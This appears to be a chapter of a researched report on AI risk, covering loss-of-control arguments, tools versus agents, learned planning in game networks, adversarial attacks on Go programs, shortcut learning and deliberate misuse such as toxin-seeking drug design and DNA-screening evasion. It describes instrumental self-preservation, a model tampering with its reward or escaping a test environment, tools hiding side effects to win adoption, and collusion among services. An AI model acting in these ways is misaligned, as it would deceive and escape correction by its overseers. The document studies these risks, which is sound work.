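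Regulators could estimate how common failures are by keeping a register of models in use, drawing a random sample and auditing each model in it the same way. They would also have to measure what patients or applicants gained, since a model with a known fault may still be better than the procedure it replaced.

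## Theoretical arguments about loss of control

Arguments about loss of control concern AI systems that people could no longer switch off or correct. Since no superintelligent system exists, they rest mostly on reasoning about how one would behave. That reasoning has several steps, and not all of them apply to a narrow, supervised system. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, for example, could switch off its alerts at any time.

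### The argument in steps

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give a recent version of the argument. In simplified form:

1. **Broad competence.** An AI system can do most of what people do with their minds, including programming and persuasion.
2. **A different goal.** It pursues a goal that differs from what people want.
3. **The ability to act.** It can do things in the world, directly or through people.
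4. **Self-preservation.** It can't achieve its goal if people switch it off, so the plans that score best tend to be ones that keep it running.

People who tried to correct such a system would then be up against a capable opponent.

A system's goal could differ from what people intended in several ways. People may specify it badly, as when a law has a loophole. The system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour afterwards. It may gain control of the mechanism that delivers its rewards. One leading developer has seen a model try this and fail. A model trained on human writing may also imitate the human drive to survive.

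Some arithmetic shows why self-preservation would be useful for so many goals. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Preventing the shutdown would raise that to 90%. In general, let g be the chance of success while running, s the chance of a shutdown, and c the chance of success that the agent gives up by spending effort on preventing one. Prevention pays when

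sg > c

The formula doesn't include the goal, which is why Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who developed the argument, expected self-preservation to follow from almost any goal. But the formula also shows when self-preservation would be useless. If a task takes two seconds, s is practically zero. And if none of a program's actions affect whether it is shut down, it can't gain anything by trying to prevent shutdown, however large s is.

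Bengio and colleagues accept that the likelihood of catastrophe is very hard to determine. They argue for precaution because the harm would be so severe, and cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10%. Their argument is a reasonable case that a system meeting all four conditions would be dangerous, but it can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

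### What a drug-ranking model lacks

A model like the one used to find halicin ranks molecules by how likely they are to stop a bacterium from growing, and a chemist uses the ranking to decide what to test.

This model contains no knowledge of people, computers or money, so it lacks the broad competence needed to plan against anyone. Reducing errors was the goal of the developers who adjusted its weights, and the finished program only calculates a number for each molecule. (Some narrow models do learn to plan, which has to be investigated through experiments on their inner workings.) The model affects the world only through the chemist, and none of its possible outputs systematically affects whether she closes the program. Every step of the argument for danger therefore fails for this model.

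A narrow system lacks broad competence, and a supervised system cannot act without a person's agreement. Both can still have goals, as a Go program has the goal of winning. Supervision is less dependable than narrowness because people accept many wrong outputs.

Aguirre and Bengio divide up the danger slightly differently. Aguirre locates it where autonomy, generality and intelligence overlap. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human site, he gives examples of systems with mainly one of these properties: an auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. He considers these the least problematic. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks they will take major effort to manage. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone but has no inclinations of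 its own, and an AI outside human control to a pet tiger.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) define agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals, and argue that the danger comes from combining it with superhuman capability. They say this danger depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. They suggest weakening these by restricting the system's actions, letting it plan only a short way ahead, or limiting what it knows, which makes it narrow.

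If loss of control requires all three pillars, removing any one should prevent most of it. However, each pillar is a matter of degree. A narrow agent still has goals and affordances, and it may get around the limits on its knowledge if it can exchange messages with more general systems. Bengio's own proposal removes the goals and leaves the knowledge as broad as possible.

### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an influential distinction between tools and agents in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his argument. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes for distance and traffic and displays the best. The driver can ignore it, and it has no reason to trick her.

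In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. A tool then displays A with an explanation, while an agent carries A out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave the action out. Karnofsky thought this would work for general AI as well as for narrow programs, and that it should be "our default picture" of how general AI would operate.

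That expectation has held up badly for general systems, since the leading companies are now building agents. It fits most narrow systems in use much better. His hope that a tool would let people see its reasoning has also held up badly, because nobody can follow a neural network's calculation. But a system can still display an answer without acting on it.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from the oracles that other writers had discussed. Those oracles answer questions, but they are usually agents that people have confined and whose goal is to answer well. The difference matters when the goal covers many questions, because an oracle that scores a point for each correct answer could score higher by manipulating people into asking easy questions, or by making the world simpler and easier to predict. A route-planning program that scores each route separately gains nothing from either.

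Both problems come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as the writer Gwern summarises it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom also noted some advantages of oracles, such as that people can easily check the answers to some kinds of question. He worried about tools too, because a sufficiently powerful search for solutions may turn up harmful plans that nobody had in mind, even if the software only displays them. This risk is much smaller for a program that searches only among molecules, though it could still find poisonous ones.

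### Advice that people cannot evaluate

In *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, Stuart Armstrong imagines people asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would achieve this, but the tool wouldn't necessarily describe its plan that way. The plan might be to run a certain algorithm, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician. People couldn't work out where these steps led, so they would depend on the tool's summary. A bad rule for writing summaries could therefore be as dangerous as a bad goal. For example, if the tool scored summaries by whether people would later agree with them, the summary of a plan that altered people's minds could score highest.

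Economists distinguish between the value of advice and its popularity. Suppose plan X would cure 90 people, but its summary mentions a serious side effect, so only 10% of officials would adopt it. Plan Y would cure 50 people, and 90% of officials would adopt it.

| | Cured if officials adopt it | Chance of adoption | Expected cures from displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan X, honest summary** | 90 | 10% | 9 |
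| **Plan Y** | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| **Plan X, side effect hidden** | 90 | 90% | 81 |

A tool that maximises the last column does best by hiding the side effect, while one that maximises the first column of figures gains nothing by hiding it, because X scores 90 either way. The engineer Eric Drexler makes this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argues that a system can optimise advice for what happens if people follow it without optimising it to make them follow it. He warns that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

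Drexler's answer deals with the incentive to deceive, but a tool without that incentive can still leave out something important. The best protection is to test advice in small steps. A drug candidate is already like a plan that nobody can evaluate by reading it, because a chemist can't tell from a molecule's structure whether it will damage the liver after six months. But she can test it in a dish, then in mice, then in a few volunteers, and stop at any point. There is no comparable way to test a plan to reorganise a government. Armstrong's objection therefore applies much more strongly to general tools that give strategic advice than to a model that ranks molecules.

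### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) tries to show that an AI system could know a great deal about the world without having goals. The paper is part of the Scientist AI project at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. The predictor it describes takes any statement in ordinary language and outputs the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor assigns a 5% probability to the claim that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

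This predictor is non-agentic but not narrow, since it would answer questions about chemistry, politics and the behaviour of other AI agents. The proposal therefore tests whether removing an AI's goals could make it safe without restricting its knowledge to a narrow domain.

The training data distinguish facts from claims. "The Earth is flat" would enter the data as the fact that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The predictor has to account for why the person wrote it, and one possible explanation is that the Earth is flat. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people, including their lies and their wish to survive. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by combining the data with a prior, which is a set of starting probabilities that favours simple explanations.

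The second requirement, consequence-invariance, is that developers may not reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people see its predictions. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly on purpose. Under consequence-invariant training, a predictor gets no credit for making its forecasts come true. It can still forecast the effects of its own predictions when someone asks.

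Finally, before the system releases an answer, separate guardrail code uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

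The main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, the paper groups all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group, and training multiplies this by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. (These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't estimate C or R for a real system.)

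The argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a serious disaster would take many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 20 answers to be wrong in a particular way, and each independently had a one in ten chance of this, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. The errors may not be independent, however, since one mistaken belief about a chemical could make all 20 answers wrong. The paper's case that dangerous predictors are rare is therefore plausible for an elaborate deception but weaker for a disaster that a single misunderstanding could cause.

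They argue that C is small because training never rewards harmful consequences and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It might still favour them by accident, if some feature that improves accuracy also tends to occur in dangerous predictors. The theorem assumes that this effect is limited.

The formal definition of consequence-invariance also has gaps. It requires training to treat certain futures alike if they are equally likely under the prior. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published prediction influences the direction. A predictor that meets the definition can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. But it could hold the number at zero. The paper concedes that the requirement is also hard to verify by observing what a system does.

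The result assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, and that nobody has chosen the data to push the predictor's answers in a harmful direction. It also leaves out several dangers:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- hostile questions designed to trick the system;
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor;
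- several predictors interacting with one another.

The paper also does not provide a finished method for sorting raw text into facts and claims, and its proposal is still a design, though the argument for it is interesting. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it has proposed experiments to test them.

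The exclusion of agents matters because Bengio intends to build one. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and then choose an action based on those estimates. He expects similar mathematics to show that this agent is safe, but the July paper doesn't contain that proof.

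### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can be accurate because it caused the outcome, as with the hypothetical cancer patients whose doctors stopped treating them. Suppose a company develops a compound only if a model predicts at least a 10% chance that it will become a medicine. If the model predicts 0%, the company drops the compound, so it never becomes a medicine and the prediction is accurate. If the model predicts 30%, the company develops the compound, and if 30% of such compounds succeed, that prediction is accurate too. Accuracy is therefore no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

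Bengio and colleagues (2026) handle this by treating the published prediction as an action whose effects the predictor can forecast. When more than one prediction would be accurate, the surrounding code chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can audit. This makes the choice visible, but someone still has to decide which outcome is better.

Developers can often avoid the problem by choosing carefully what a narrow model predicts. For example, a company's opinion of a molecule affects whether it becomes a medicine, but not whether it kills bacteria in a dish. The model's predictions still affect which molecules chemists test, and so which results are available to train its successor. If developers retrain the model only on molecules it ranked highly, retraining may never correct its mistakes about the rest.

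### One model in four set-ups

The same drug-ranking model can be part of very different systems. The table shows when each argument begins to apply as developers connect the model to more things.

| Set-up | Decisions left to people | Arguments that begin to apply |
|---|---|---|
| **It ranks molecules** | What to test, and everything after that | People may follow advice they can't evaluate; predictions may affect outcomes |
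| **It orders tests** | The budget and the permitted tests | Choosing data is a form of action |
| **It runs the laboratory** | The reward, the safety limits and when to stop | A badly specified reward; pressure to remove people; a limited form of self-preservation |
| **A general agent uses it** | The overall instruction | The full argument for loss of control; combined services acting as one agent |

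The ranking model's weights could be identical in all four. What changes is the software around it.

### When the model orders tests

In the second set-up, a program uses the model's predictions to choose which molecules to test next, and sends the orders to a supplier. Gwern's main argument begins to apply here. He thinks agents will beat tools at understanding the world as well as at acting in it, because a learner improves faster when it can choose its data.

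For example, suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest of 1,023 doses that stops a bacterium, and knows that the highest dose works. If she has to choose all her tests in advance, she may need 1,022 of them to be certain. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she can start in the middle, discard half the remaining doses each time, and finish in ten tests. Gwern mentions statistical designs that choose data as they go and gain 50% or more over designs that divide the tests evenly.

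He also offers a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only give answers, which matches a tool's performance, and it can do better when other actions help. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when actions are unhelpful. The proof also compares only performance, and the extra options that let an agent do better include some that could cause harm.

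The dose example supports Gwern on usefulness, but it also shows that much of the benefit requires little agency, since halving a list of doses involves no planning beyond that task. Karnofsky had already suggested letting a tool collect data through a fixed set of safe, simple actions and propose any others to a person. Bengio and colleagues (2025) similarly think a predictor could help design experiments without becoming an agent trained to seek rewards. AlphaFold2 shows that choosing data isn't always necessary either, since it became superhuman by learning from measurements people had already made.

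The new risk at this stage is mostly waste or accident. The program might spend its budget on useless molecules or order a dangerous one. A spending limit and a list of forbidden substances would help with both. The program has no use for anything outside the supplier's catalogue.

### When the model runs the laboratory

In the third set-up, the program also controls robots that make the molecules, test them and read the results. It receives a reward for each success and keeps running overnight. The system now has a goal and a good range of physical actions, though its knowledge is still limited to chemistry.

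Gwern's economic argument applies more strongly here. If people account for half the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can never make it more than twice as fast. In general, if people account for a share h of the time and the rest becomes k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose each round of experiments takes ten days, including one for a chemist's review. Removing the review would save 10% of the time. If better robots cut the other nine days to one, each round would take two days, and removing the review would save 50%. As the machines get faster, the review takes up a larger share of each round, which gives companies more reason to remove it. Whether they will do so also depends on law, liability and the cost of mistakes.

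Drexler is less worried about this. He thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, such as which diseases to work on, and that human oversight can be a source of value. His view is most convincing for decisions that people make once a year, and less convincing than Gwern's for those that come up every hour.

The system may also earn its reward in the wrong way. If it gets a point for each dish in which no bacteria grow, it can score perfectly by adding disinfectant or leaving the bacteria out. This would be expensive and annoying, but the chemists would discover it when they repeated the experiment, and they could turn the robots off.

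Something like self-preservation could appear even in this narrow system. Suppose a safety officer stops the robots whenever a gas sensor goes above a limit, and the program gets no reward for a run she stops. Reinforcement learning will then favour any behaviour that keeps the reading low, such as using reactions that give off less gas or running reactions far from the sensor. The program would have learned by trial and error to avoid being stopped, without having any model of the officer.

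This is a good reason not to assume that narrow agents are harmless. But the remedy is fairly ordinary, because the program can't make new plans when people change its setup. People can add sensors, exclude stopped runs from training, or cut the power. Aguirre would also require a guarantee that limits what any autonomous system can do. He means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, which engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields.

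### When a general agent uses the model

In the fourth set-up, a company tells a general-purpose agent to develop a profitable antibiotic. The agent can write software, send emails, hire contractors and spend money, and it uses the ranking model as one of its tools. All four steps of the argument for danger could now apply. The agent has broad competence, a goal that people may have described badly, many ways to act, and information about the people who might shut it down. The ranking model is still narrow, but this no longer limits the whole system. The model gives the agent a superhuman skill it might otherwise lack.

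A general system that only gives advice might also lead people to let it act on their behalf. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) points out that someone who asks a powerful planning tool for the best plan already has a uniquely useful resource, the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry out the work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and claims that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. Its examples include an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Such cases are evidence about general language models and don't show that a model trained only to score molecules would develop the same way.

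Drexler proposes an alternative to a single general agent. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating text or designing a component. Together, the services could do almost anything, including developing new services, without any one of them having a broad goal. People who wanted an antibiotic could use one service to choose a target, another to rank molecules and a third to plan the tests.

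One objection is that a collection of narrow services might itself behave like a general agent. Suppose one service picks diseases, a second designs drugs, a third writes the advertising, and a fourth adjusts the other three according to sales. None of them has the goal of selling drugs to people who don't need them, but together they could drift towards doing so. If the combined system also controlled budgets and computers, it might become hard to stop, even if no single component resisted.

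Drexler replies that a system of many agents is structured differently from a single agent, and needn't pursue any single goal even if each of its parts does. He argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that people can readily disrupt it. For example, a company could have one service check another's work, train the two on different data, and let them exchange only the information the task requires. Aguirre also favours combining components in ways people can monitor.

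These precautions would make deliberate collusion harder, but they don't rule out a harmful feedback loop, which requires no collusion. Drexler himself says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study, and that advanced services could make it easier to build a dangerous agent. To judge a collection of narrow systems, people would have to examine what it does as a whole, who can change its instructions, and whether people can stop one part without another restarting it.

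## Studies of planning and hidden weaknesses in narrow models

Developers train a network by rewarding good outputs, but don't choose how it produces them. A narrow model might therefore learn to plan, or acquire an aim, without anyone programming it to. Researchers have looked for planning inside networks that play games, where it's easy to tell a good move from a bad one. Others have tested whether a model that is superhuman on average can still fail badly.

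### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either, because all the searching happened during training.

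A network could learn to run its own search if searching helped with its task. This is called learned optimisation. Developers write the training objective, but the search pursues a learned objective that training produces. The two need to agree only on the training cases, so they may differ on others.

Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same rewards. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the second program may go skilfully to the chair. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, though only as an analogy. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains with other aims, so some people choose not to have children.

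"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" defines an optimiser by how it works inside, so researchers can't tell whether a model is one from its behaviour alone.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a separate search program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Its developers trained it to reproduce the search program's choices but didn't build in any way of looking ahead.

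The team started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. The team wanted to know whether the network was already using information about the rook's move when it chose the knight's move.

The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied one square's numbers from the altered run into the original. When they did this for the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88 in one of the middle layers. For a move that started with a probability of 50%, or odds of 1, this means

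new odds = e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15

new probability = 0.15/1.15 ≈ 13%

The team left out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, because both obviously matter. Among the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%.

About 1.5 million numbers in the network control how information passes between squares. The team found that one of them links the landing squares of the player's first and second moves. Setting that number to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. The researchers also trained a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network.

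A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The alterations are therefore more important, and they are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But the team chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the results don't show how often the network does it in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the player's fourth move, though they were faint at that distance. He also found evidence that the network processes alternative lines of play. Both results varied a lot with the type of position.

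The network can look ahead to the right move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. The look-ahead appeared to be working normally. In 97% of these puzzles, a separate output, which estimates the chance of winning, also rated the correct move above the one the network chose.

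The researchers then adjusted the internal numbers to make the network less cautious, and it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network newly solved 519 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

The training objective didn't require this caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the puzzles, it strongly favoured the correct move in nearly all of them. Cautious play probably worked well in the training games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake. This resembles the maze example, although a habit of playing safe is much less than a goal.

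### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error. The agent had no separate search program and no built-in model of how its moves would change the warehouse.

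The team trained probes on the agent's internal numbers to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five turns before moving.

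To find out whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with both a short and a long solution. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the agent's internal numbers so that squares on the short route read as "never", and added the direction that led onto the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer altered | Long route for the agent | Long route for a box |
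|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Changes of similar size based on random probes succeeded 28–34% of the time for the agent's route and 4–32% for the box's. When the researchers rewrote the agent's plan, it usually followed the new one.

Bush and colleagues found evidence that the agent compares and revises plans, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser more closely than the original chess results did. But the experiments tested for plans and didn't identify a learned objective that differed from the training objective.

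### Planning without aims about the world

The Sokoban agent receives a description of an 8 × 8 grid of boxes and walls and chooses a direction to move. It therefore has no information about the people running the program and no move that affects whether they shut it down. The chess network has similar limits. Both can plan within a game, but the experiments give no reason to think that either has any aim outside it.

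A narrow model could still learn the wrong aim within its own domain. In the maze example, the program would waste time visiting red chairs, and its developers could discover this by painting a door blue. This would be a failure of reliability, and they could still correct the program or switch it off.

These results show that narrow models can plan without being programmed to. Any argument that they are safe therefore has to rely on limits to the other components of agency, such as what the models know and what they can do.

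### Superhuman Go programs that lose

KataGo, a publicly available Go program, is far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat it. This attacker practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then fail to defend it when it was about to be captured.

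The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to add positions from the attack to the training games. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network processing the board in small neighbourhoods.

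All three defended programs lost to newly trained attackers. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues and a 27% figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original | 10 million | 72% |
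| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
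| New type of network | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The version of KataGo trained for nine rounds rarely lost to attackers it had trained against, and one new attacker almost stopped winning when KataGo searched further. The 27% and 56% figures are for different attackers, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current versions.

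Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, the researchers suspect the training method, though they haven't proved that it is the cause. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, which may do little to make it explore such unusual positions.

A weakness that almost never comes up has little effect on average skill, but an opponent can make it come up in every game. Suppose a bank's model catches 99% of fraud, and all the fraud it misses follows one odd pattern. If a tenth of the criminals learn the pattern, the model will catch only about 89%. Proteins don't change in response to AlphaFold2's predictions, so high average accuracy is better evidence of reliability in biology than in fraud detection. Even in biology, a program that designs molecules to score well on a model may find ones that the model overrates.

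The blunders in these games are easy for people to avoid, so even a moderately good player watching KataGo might catch one. But she would also be tempted to overrule strange but brilliant moves, as grandmasters did with some of AlphaZero's.

### A chest drain mistaken for a disease

Hidden weaknesses can also cause harm when nobody is looking for them. In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube, or chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. A model learning to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays may learn to recognise the tube instead.

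In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that most pneumothorax X-rays in a widely used public collection showed a chest drain. These patients had already received treatment, so they were in much less danger than those whose collapsed lung nobody had noticed. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a model trained on the collection had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. Later researchers found the same pattern in a second collection.

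An overall score can hide this gap. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have drains, and the model has to distinguish both groups from the same set of other X-rays. Then

overall AUC = 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91

A hospital that bought the model to find untreated patients would get 0.77.

This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data. The drain is comparable to the red paint in the maze, except that this model only classifies images and doesn't pursue a goal. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, such as pen marks on photographs of skin lesions and the position of patients in COVID-19 scans.

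Held-out images from the same collection don't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works on them too. Testers have to separate the images with drains from those without, so someone must first think of drains and label them. A better network design may not help much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a comparison across four X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of data. Researchers still use chest drains to test possible remedies, as in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026).

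### From small domains to larger models

The chess and Sokoban experiments show that planning can emerge from training without anyone building it in, but not how often this happens. Both games reward planning unusually strongly, and Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

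These networks show no sign of aims about the world, but that is little reassurance about larger models. A chess network has no information about its operators, whereas a general model was trained on a great deal of text about people, computers and how companies shut programs down. Experiments on board games can't show whether a general model would form aims about these things.

Tseng and colleagues argue that reliability will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go. They reason that Go should favour the defender, because the program is far better than any human, the attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and resisting attacks needn't reduce the program's ordinary skill. That seems plausible, but their attackers could practise against a fixed copy of the program. A company that runs its own model can limit how often people query it and update it when an attack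 appears.

Larger models are also harder to examine. When a model plays a board game, researchers can guess that information about a future move will be stored at the square where the piece will land, and then test the guess. They have no similar starting point when looking for a plan to persuade someone of something.

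## Evidence on deliberate misuse

Most of the failures described so far happened to people who wanted a good result. Human control offers no protection when the person in control wants to do harm.

Many narrow models in chemistry and biology are dual-use, meaning the same knowledge has both helpful and harmful uses. Models that predict toxicity are a clear example.

### A drug-design program set to look for poisons

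Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to design drugs for rare diseases. One of its models predicted toxicity so that the design program could avoid toxic compounds. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons then invited the company to a conference to discuss how people might misuse such technology.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration in which the researchers set a drug-discovery program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known nerve agents that had not been in the training data, and others were new.

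The team made none of these molecules, so nobody knows how many are as poisonous as predicted. Many probably aren't, since even a good model can be wrong about most of its proposals. But the list included known nerve agents, which suggests that the search was leading toward molecules that really are toxic.

Urbina and colleagues recommended that developers offer such models through an online service, where they can see and refuse requests, and that universities teach computing students about misuse. Precautions against loss of control would have made no difference here, because the program stayed within chemistry, did what its users asked and stopped when they wanted it to.

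### Screening DNA orders

A protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, which usually means ordering DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies screen orders. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that they compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer seems suspicious, and decide whether to fulfil, delay or reject the order.

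Screening software that compares sequences can miss harmful proteins, because two proteins can have different sequences and still do the same thing. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers used freely available design programs to produce more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands got past the software.

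The team worked with the screening providers on an update before publishing. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial, the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, those that seemed most likely to work like the original protein. The tests took place entirely on computers, so it's unclear how many of the variants, caught or missed, would be harmful in reality.

A follow-up tested four updated screening programs on redesigned sequences that had been split into short pieces. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports that two of the four detected the pieces reliably, exceeding the standard in the US screening framework. The other two improved after a further upgrade. Despite these good results, Horvitz considers it urgent to develop other screening methods.

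DNA screening software looks for relatives of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called it a significant future challenge to predict which entirely new proteins would be harmful. From 13 October 2026, a new US federal standard requires companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Ram (2026) noted on 2 October in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

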